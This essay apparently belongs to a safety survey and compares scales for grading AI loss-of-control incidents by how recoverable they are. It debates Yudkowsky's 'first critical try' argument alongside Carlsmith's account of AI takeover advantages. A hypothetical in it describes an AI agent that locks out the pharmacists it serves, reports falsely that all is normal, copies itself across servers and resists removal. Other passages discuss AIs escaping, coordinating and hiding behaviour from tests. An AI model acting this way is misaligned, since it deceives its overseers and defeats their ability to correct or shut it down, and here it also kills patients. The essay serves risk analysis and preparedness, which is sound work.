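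*Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats these levels as similar in logic to Apollo's grades and calls loss of control "a matter of degree". The resemblance is limited, because up to Level 3 the levels track where and how often people have seen a worrying behaviour, and recovery matters only at Level 5. A dangerous failure that happened once, without warning, could go straight from Level 0 to Level 5. The scale therefore tracks accumulating evidence better than it measures how hard a particular failure would be to undo. The institute's definition does address recovery, since it includes the operator's inability to "revert" unwanted outcomes.

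*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight that leads to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The definition does not specify whether control can be regained. The researchers found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on the best warning signs. Their main recommendations include a shared definition and rehearsed procedures for raising the alarm.

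In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts the 2026 international definition of loss of control and first separates failures where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. He divides the costly ones into accidental failures, such as several AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, and adversarial failures, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it. He ranks responses separately. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre, Class 1 measures restrict critical infrastructure, and Class 2 measures shut it down on a scale likely to harm billions of people. He uses "sub-LOC" for cases in which oversight has weakened but people have a straightforward way to regain full control.

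Gruetzemacher treats the reversibility of a failure as something that preparation can change. If engineers give people a physical means of shutting down power plants that no software can override, a failure that would have been impossible to reverse may become merely very expensive to reverse. His plan also has a counterpart to the deeper cut in nutrients that a lake with hysteresis needs. The shutdown has to last until the AI system is removed, because reconnecting the networks earlier would put authorities back where they started.

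### One failure on every scale

A hypothetical case shows how much the scales disagree. Suppose an AI agent orders medicines for 400 hospitals in one European country. After an update, it treats pharmacists who change its orders as a source of error. It locks them out, reports that everything is normal, copies itself to backup servers and restarts from them whenever engineers remove it. After three weeks, the engineers cut the hospitals off from the internet, wipe every server and regain control. The episode costs $900 million, and 1,000 patients die because their medicines do not arrive.

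On Apollo's scale, a cost of $900 million scores 60.7, just below the boundary of 62. Counting each death as $50,000, the figure used for extinction, adds $50 million and raises the score to 60.9, so by cost the failure is still a Deviation. But Stix and colleagues describe a Deviation as simple to stop at low or no cost. Stopping this failure took three weeks and a national disconnection, so by their description it is a Bounded loss of control.

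The hospitals lost the ability to direct or shut down the system, so the failure fits the literal wording of the EU's Code. It fits the 2025 international definition until the engineers work out how to remove the agent. Whether it fits the 2026 wording depends on whether $900 million is "extremely costly", which it is for the hospitals but perhaps not for a rich country. The deaths make it a serious incident under the AI Act, whatever happens to the infrastructure.

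On the institute's scale, a single incident in real use belongs at Level 2. But the agent deceived its operators, resisted removal and took over servers without permission. These are three signs in one case, along with concealment and measurable harm, as at Level 4. Corrective measures also failed for three weeks, as at Level 5. The incident's level depends on whether a case must meet all of a level's conditions or only some.

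Gruetzemacher's scheme would class the failure as adversarial, with a Class 1 response, but he limits his framework to catastrophic and existential risks, so the failure may not qualify. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the pharmacists lost control of ordering, but a hospital that obtained medicines by telephone kept control of its patients' treatment.

Suppose the engineers restore the hospitals but never find every copy, and a few run indefinitely on strangers' computers without doing further harm.

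| Scale or definition | Every copy removed after three weeks | Some harmless copies never found |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's grades, by cost | Deviation (61) | Deviation (61) |
| EU Code, read literally | Loss of control for three weeks | Loss of control without end |
| International report, 2025 | Loss of control until a path appears | Loss of control |
| International report, 2026 | Depends on what counts as extremely costly | Loss of control, because regaining it is impossible |
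| Institute's warning levels | Between 2 and 5 | Between 2 and 5 |
| RAND | Loss of control, with no agreed trigger for an emergency | The same |
| Gruetzemacher | Extremely costly and adversarial, if it qualifies | Impossible, if it qualifies |
| Chin and colleagues | Pharmacists lose control for a time | The same, since the copies disturb nobody's goals |

The surviving copies make the failure permanent but no more expensive, so it moves to the most extreme category on Gruetzemacher's scale and stays where it was on Apollo's.

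## Whether degrees of recoverability answer the single-try argument

Several of the published scales have a top grade for failures that nobody could repair. Yudkowsky's argument that people get only one critical try concerns only that grade. He thinks a superintelligence with the wrong goals would probably cause such a failure, and that practising on smaller failures will not teach people enough to prevent it. A scale of recoverability answers his argument only if it gives people reason to doubt one of those judgements or to act differently in light of them.

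### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky set out the argument in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work about as well as people.) He imagines a level of ability at which an AI system that wanted to kill everyone would succeed. Developers can run a faulty system below that level, study what went wrong and build another, but a bad enough fault above it would kill everyone. The first system above that level therefore has to be safe, and its developers can learn how to make it safe only from systems below it. He thinks people would solve the problem within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries.

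He argues that developers cannot avoid the line. If the leading group stopped at weak systems, several others could build a dangerous one about two years later. Weak systems may also lack many of the faults that matter. For example, an AI has to be fairly capable before it can fool its developers by behaving well. If about half of a superintelligence's faults appear later than this one, they will first appear in systems that may already be hiding things.

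Yudkowsky would accept a system that stopped others from building a dangerous AI, even if it had nearly a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He counts the problem as solved if anyone survives. The critical-try question therefore puts a flattering chatbot in the same class as a pandemic that kills a third of humanity, because people would survive both.

### Three projects without a second attempt

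In May 2026 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay that describes three disasters. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to weaken. Its engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio so that they could fix such problems. On 11 November 1982 they sent an update to stop the battery from draining too far, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Before the update, the weakening battery would have ranked as a recoverable fault, but the attempted repair left the engineers unable to send any further corrections.

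NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the chemistry and had tested its equipment on Earth, but no test reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

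France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, in 1929. The French left a gap at the Ardennes forest because their generals expected a German army to need at least three days to get through, and more probably a week, which was enough time to bring up French troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through too fast for the French to respond, and France fell.

Yudkowsky concludes from these cases that a project can be irretrievable even if many of its parts are recoverable. French soldiers could lose a skirmish and win the next one, but France could not lose the war and refight it from 1929. The founders of a shoe company can make many bad shoes before a good one, but they usually get only one attempt at the company. Similarly, developers may correct hundreds of faults in AI systems without showing that they could correct the one that matters most.

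He adds that a safe test can never fully reproduce a dangerous situation. Lending someone ten dollars does not show whether they would steal a billion, because a patient thief would return the ten. An AI that cannot yet defeat its developers may likewise behave well for reasons that would no longer apply once it could.

The three cases show that careful people sometimes suffer failures they cannot correct. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens, because Yudkowsky picked them to illustrate the point. A commenter on the essay noted that the German attack was also a single attempt and it succeeded, so a critical try is not necessarily likely to fail.

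Other commenters corrected the military history, noting that the forts were partly meant to push a German attack into Belgium and the Netherlands, where the French army could meet it. The plan was more sensible than it sounds, but the army still could not recover after the breakthrough in the Ardennes.

Two of the losses were also less final than they first seem. Allied armies liberated France in 1944, so the defeat was reversed within about four years, though with terrible suffering and largely by outside forces. In 1996 NASA launched another orbiter that carried several of the same instruments as the Mars Observer, and Yudkowsky grants that the loss of the probe was not final for humanity. Whether a failure is irretrievable depends on who might try again, and human extinction is a special case because it would leave no one to help or to make another attempt.

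### Learning something and learning enough

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to the 2022 list that Yudkowsky often blurs the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier failures. Christiano thought that experiments and trial and error would teach people a great deal. Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, commented that talk of a first critical try plays down the value of earlier, non-critical tries. He suggested that AI systems might behave deceptively before they were good at deceiving people, which would give researchers some chances to practise dealing with it.

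Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Yudkowsky published the 2026 essay, collected these replies beneath it and argued that they mostly missed the point. Yudkowsky had already written in 2022 that people could gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. Another commenter offered an analogy. If someone asks whether this month's paintings will sell for enough to pay the rent, telling them that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer the question. Both sides agree that people will learn something from weaker systems, but they disagree about whether it will be enough.

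Another commenter reread the 2022 list and judged Christiano's summary mildly exaggerated and Marks's accurate. That seems fair, because the list does mention information from weaker systems but spends much of its length on reasons why that information will not transfer.

In the same discussion, Marks restated his view that there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI ability, so he accepts that there will be critical tries. But he thinks work on weaker systems can substantially change that chance. People could use those systems to study alignment, strengthen the world's defences and do some of the safety research. How much this helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble later ones. Marks credits a commenter he calls Ryan with observing that the disagreement is about quantities,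 which the essay does little to settle.

People disagree about how many differences between old and new systems it would take to cause a disaster. A commenter suggested that Yudkowsky thinks one is probably enough, while optimists either assume it would take more or think each difference is less likely. Suppose a superintelligence might differ from earlier systems in ten important ways, each with an independent 5 per cent chance. If any one difference is fatal, the chance of disaster is about 40 per cent. If it takes three, the chance is about 1 per cent. Two people could therefore agree on how likely each difference is and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

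NASA's experience does not settle which of them is right. Its engineers learned enough from earlier missions to get the Mars Observer almost to Mars, but not enough to get it into orbit. The moon landings are the standard example on the other side, because engineers learned enough from less dangerous flights to land people safely on the first attempt. Yudkowsky's strongest reason for expecting AI to be harder is that an AI, unlike a rocket, can notice that engineers are testing it.

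### Carlsmith's four kinds of advantage

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether a critical try has to happen at all. He first shows that critical tries, in a loose sense, are common. Anyone who drinks from a bottle of water is trusting that it contains no deadly poison and could not learn from being wrong, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. A critical try is alarming only if there is good reason to think it might fail.

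He then ties the idea to a decisive strategic advantage, the position of an AI, or a set of AIs, that would succeed in disempowering humanity if it tried. Until AIs reach that position, people are safe partly because AIs could not take over, but afterwards people are safe only if the AIs choose not to. On this account, the first critical try is the first time that safety depends on the AIs' motives, and Carlsmith notes that people may not know when it happens. He distinguishes four ways AIs could gain such an advantage.

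| Kind of advantage | What would disempower people | How easily people could avoid it, in Carlsmith's view |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent acting alone | Plausible and worth working towards, by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to any one agent |
| Coordination | A set of agents that are able to act together and do so | Harder, though people could limit how agents communicate and rely less on some agents to restrain others |
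| Short-term correlation | Many agents seeking power at about the same time without coordinating | Harder still, because preventing coordination is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents seeking power over a long period without coordinating | Easier than over a short period, because people have time to deal with each attempt |

The most obvious defence against a single powerful agent is to have other powerful agents watch it, but those agents could coordinate with it. The more of the world's security they provide, the more easily they could take over if they all joined in. Agents that cannot communicate unobserved may be unable to plan together, and people could also use tools that are not agents, or technologies that favour defenders. Carlsmith still expects that, if development continues unabated, some set of agents will eventually be able to take over if they coordinate.

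Agents could also act at the same time without planning to. A war might make seizing power easier for all of them, or one agent's attempt might prompt others to join in.

Recovery time matters most for long-term correlation. Suppose agents escape from their developers at random, on average once every six months, and people can cope with up to three escaped agents at a time. If each clean-up takes a month, the chance that four or more are at large on a given day is about 1 in 36,000. If each takes a year, it is about 1 in 7. Every escape in this example is recoverable, and the danger comes only from slow recovery. A scale that included clean-up time would help people anticipate this danger, but asking whether a first critical try exists would not.

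Some critics argue that "last try" would be a better name than "first try", because general AI systems already exist and are too weak to disempower anyone, so a dangerous one will arrive after many attempts. This is a reasonable objection to the word "first", and it supports the view that people will have some evidence before a dangerous system arrives. The try would still be "critical", though, because nobody could try again if it failed.

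A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay draws a related distinction between a critical try and a deadline. If astronomers spot an asteroid early enough, engineers can send a mission to deflect it, see it fail and send another. If they instead build a shield close to the Earth, they find out whether it works only when the asteroid arrives. The asteroid is equally deadly in both cases, but only the shield is a critical try. Carlsmith's proposal for preventing any single agent from gaining an advantage also aims to avoid a critical try, by leaving somebody able to respond after a failure.

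One commenter raised the possibility that an AI attempting a takeover also faces a critical try, and that its first attempt would probably fail. Another doubted that a failed attempt would do much to prevent later ones. Much depends on what people do after the first attempt. Carlsmith expects that they could learn from catching an AI in the act, but only if the developers stop using the system, or understand it well enough to fix it, before it tries again.

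### Novelty and the speed of correction

In the 2026 discussion, a commenter defined the two adjectives in "first critical try" separately. A try is critical if its failure would be unacceptable, and it is a first try to the degree that it differs from everything before it. Launching a rocket into orbit when nothing has yet reached space is nearly as much a first try as a launch can be. Sending a new crew to the International Space Station in a capsule built just like ten that have made the trip safely is hardly a first try, though the crew's lives are at stake in both launches.

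The commenter still agreed with Yudkowsky that superintelligence would be near the novel end. Developers often change several parts of a model at once. A capable AI may also be able to tell whether it is running a whole research programme or is in a test that imitates one. Even an AI that never chose to deceive anyone might change its mind after millions of copies had spent months exchanging ideas that no test had included. These are reasons to expect some novelty, but they don't show how much of it would matter, which Ryan and Marks had identified as the real dispute.

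There may also be several critical tries in a row. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, a well-behaved generation could still produce a dangerous successor. Marks expects the series to end after a finite number of rounds, either in catastrophe or when people hand over to AIs that can manage the rest. Another commenter thought that improvement would continue through many more transitions, long after superintelligence.

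Over a long series of rounds, the total risk depends on how quickly the risk per round falls. If the chance of an irrecoverable failure is 10 per cent in the first round, 5 per cent in the second, 3.3 per cent in the third and so on, the total reaches about 37 per cent after 50 rounds and keeps rising towards 100 per cent. If the chance instead falls with the square of the round number, to 2.5 per cent in the second round and 1.1 per cent in the third, the total never exceeds 16 per cent. In either case, a developer could report that every generation was safer than the last.

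A commenter who used control theory, the engineering of self-correcting systems, offered another graded reading, in which a project is lost when it goes off course faster than anyone can correct it. Viking's engineers lost the ability to correct anything when the antenna moved. The Mars Observer's engineers could have acted, but they had no sensor that showed the vapour building up. The French expected the Germans to move more slowly, and their own troops to respond faster, than they did. An AI might act faster than people can respond, and also slow their response by hiding what it is doing.

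These speeds determine how recoverable a fault is. Suppose the number of copies of a rogue program doubles every day, and responders can remove at most 100 copies. They have to notice the program within about six and a half days. If the number doubles every week instead, they have about 46 days. An organisation that checks its computers weekly can therefore recover in the second case, but may not be able to in the first.

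*Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* applies control theory to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. It argues that a good starting point won't be enough and that people will need to keep adjusting these systems as they change. This fits the degrees view, because it treats the ability to correct a system as something to maintain and measure. But continuous correction means sending many updates, and if one is as faulty as the Viking update, people may be unable to reach the system afterward.

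Slower progress would give people more time to correct mistakes, but it wouldn't remove the critical try. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that a sudden intelligence explosion has long featured in their institute's thinking, but denies that the argument for danger depends on one. If that is right, people can't dismiss the argument just because they expect gradual progress, though they can still hope to learn more from the extra steps.

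### The two questions in numbers

The question "Is there a critical try?" has a yes or no answer, and the answer can be the same in situations that call for very different decisions. Suppose that developers release 50 powerful AI systems and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing seriously. They should expect about five failures. In one world, 1 failure in 100 is unrecoverable. Each release then has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing one, and the chance of at least one in 50 releases is

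1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 per cent

In a second world, 1 failure in 10 is unrecoverable, so each release has a 1 per cent chance and the total is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5 per cent

Both worlds have critical tries, since any release could be the last. The table shows how the same measures would change the total risk in each.

| | 1 failure in 100 is unrecoverable | 1 failure in 10 is unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|
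| Expected failures in 50 releases | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of at least one unrecoverable failure | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| The same, if developers halve the failure rate | 2.5% | 22.2% |
| The same, if they make unrecoverable failures a tenth as common among failures | 0.5% | 4.9% |

Making failures easier to recover from can therefore reduce the risk as much as preventing them. Developers would have to cut the failure rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent to lower the risk from 39.5 per cent to 4.9 per cent by prevention alone. Keeping offline copies of essential systems, or a means of cutting power that no software can override, might lower it as much without improving the AI. People who think only about passing the critical try could overlook such measures.

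Whether to release at all depends on how bad an unrecoverable failure would be. If the loss is measured in units of the benefit from one release, a release is worth making in the first world if the loss is below 1,000 units, and in the second only if it is below 100. For losses between 100 and 1,000, whether to release depends on the share of failures that are unrecoverable.

Yudkowsky's side can fairly reply that if the loss is the death of everyone alive and the end of any human future, it is probably far greater than 1,000 times the benefit of one release, and developers should not go ahead in either world. A finer scale would not change that decision. It would still matter if not releasing also carried a risk of catastrophe, for instance because a less careful developer would go first, since people would then have to compare the two risks.

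The calculation also assumes that every release is equally dangerous, which Yudkowsky denies. Suppose instead that the systems in the first 40 releases are too weak to cause an unrecoverable failure, and that half of all failures in the last 10 are unrecoverable. The average share of failures that are unrecoverable is still 1 in 10, and the chance of an unrecoverable failure is still about 40 per cent. But after 40 releases the developers would have seen about four failures and recovered from all of them. That record would look excellent but would contain no direct information about the last 10 releases, which carry all the risk of an unrecoverable failure.

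Even if the danger stays constant, a short record does little to distinguish the two worlds. The chance of recovering from five failures out of five is 95 per cent in the first world and 59 per cent in the second. After those five recoveries, someone who initially thought the two worlds equally likely should put the chance of the more dangerous one at about 38 per cent. It would take about 30 recoveries in a row to bring that down to 5 per cent.

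### What an average recovery time hides

Reducing a scale of recoverability to a single figure can hide the critical try. Suppose engineers repair 99 of 100 failures in three days each and never repair the last. The average repair time is three days. It would still be three days if they had repaired only 90 at the same speed, because unrepaired failures have no repair time to include. Published averages for recovering ecosystems similarly leave out those that do not recover.

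An analyst might try to fix this by counting each unrepaired failure as a year. The averages would then be 6.6 days and 39.2 days. The second looks like a fairly slow but ordinary recovery, although none of the 100 failures took close to 39 days. The median, the middle value when the times are in order, does not help either, because it is three days in both cases.

The share of failures still unrepaired after a week, a month and a year is more informative. In the example, this share would stay at 1 per cent in one case and 10 per cent in the other, and it is the figure that matters for a critical try. Some unrepaired failures may only be slow to repair, so the report should also state how long the observation lasted.

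A count of failures also gives the same weight to a damaged database and a disabled power grid. A developer could lower its share of unrecoverable failures by releasing more harmless products, whose failures are quick to fix, without making its dangerous releases any safer. Grouping failures by how capable the system was and how much access it had would avoid this.

### Acting before the grade is known

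The best argument for a scale of recoverability is that people can act on it. They can rehearse shutdowns, keep staff who can work without AI and find out which faults return after a repair. If a type of fault took a week to correct this year and a month next year, that would be a warning even if no failure had yet been permanent. Gradual loss of control through dependence also fits a scale better than the idea of a single try, because there might never be one moment that counted as the try.

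A scale of recoverability can also help people turn critical failures into ordinary ones. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay hoped that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could do this by catching a failure early. Success would change that failure's grade, but it would not settle whether critical tries exist, because some other failure could still be critical.

The main argument against relying on a scale is that people may learn the grade only by trying to recover. OpenAI's clean-up of its shared software in July 2026 looked sufficient until agents set up a new message board. Viking's engineers had already sent the update when they discovered that they could not recover. In both cases, a grade given in advance would have been too optimistic. A grade known only in hindsight helps people learn from a failure but is less useful for deciding whether to risk one.

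The recoverability of a lake is easier to judge in advance than that of an AI failure, because managers can study other lakes without resistance. A lake that never recovers when pollution stops is as hard a case as ecology offers, but managers can still measure its condition and work on it unobstructed. An AI might hide its condition and block attempts to correct it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face do not seem to have been trying to stop anyone from correcting them, so their removal is weak evidence about agents that do resist correction.

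That objection is serious but does not make all preparation useless. Some measures, such as a manual control on a power station, work whatever the AI intends, provided it cannot dissuade or stop the person who has to use them. Developers could also grade a failure by the worst behaviour a system is capable of, rather than the behaviour they expect. For a superintelligence, that cautious grade might well be "unrecoverable" for almost every serious fault, so the scale would again lead to Yudkowsky's conclusion.

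Arrow and Fisher's 1974 argument about the redwoods gives people a reason to wait when they don't know whether a step is reversible. Suppose that releasing a system is worth 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it causes an unrecoverable failure, and that the chance of failure is 5 per cent. Releasing it now is worth 95 − 50, or 45, on average. If a year's delay reduces the benefit to 90 but allows a perfect test, waiting is worth 0.95 × 90, or 85.5, so keeping the option open adds 40.5.

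No test of a superintelligence will be perfect. If it detects only a share c of the dangerous systems and never rejects a safe one, the value of waiting falls to

85.5 − 50 × (1 − c)

Waiting a year is still better than releasing immediately if the test detects more than 19 per cent of dangerous systems, so even a fairly poor test justifies the delay.

If the loss is 10,000 instead of 1,000, releasing now is worth −405, so the developer should not do it. Releasing after the test is worth 85.5 − 500 × (1 − c), which is positive only if the test detects more than 83 per cent of dangerous systems. The developer learns a good deal from a test that catches half of them whichever loss applies, but with a loss of 10,000 that is not enough to justify a release. If the loss is large and the tests miss too much, Christiano and Marks can be right that work on weaker systems is informative, and Yudkowsky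 can still be right that nobody should proceed.

If the faults appear only in systems above the dangerous level, however, another year of testing weaker systems may raise c very little, and a rival may release a similar system in the meantime. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that a ban on superintelligence would also be a single attempt, and that people could fail to enforce it. A failed ban would be easier to survive than a failed superintelligence, though, because governments that noticed the failure could try again with better inspections, which would be impossible after extinction.

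The same reasoning favours taking reversible steps first, and a scale of recoverability directly helps to order them. A developer could start by running a new system on isolated machines, then give it to a few customers who can manage without it, and put off publishing its weights or letting it run a power grid. Each early step would provide information with little permanent harm. The last step still cannot be undone, and the earlier steps would justify it only if the system had no reason to behave differently at that point.
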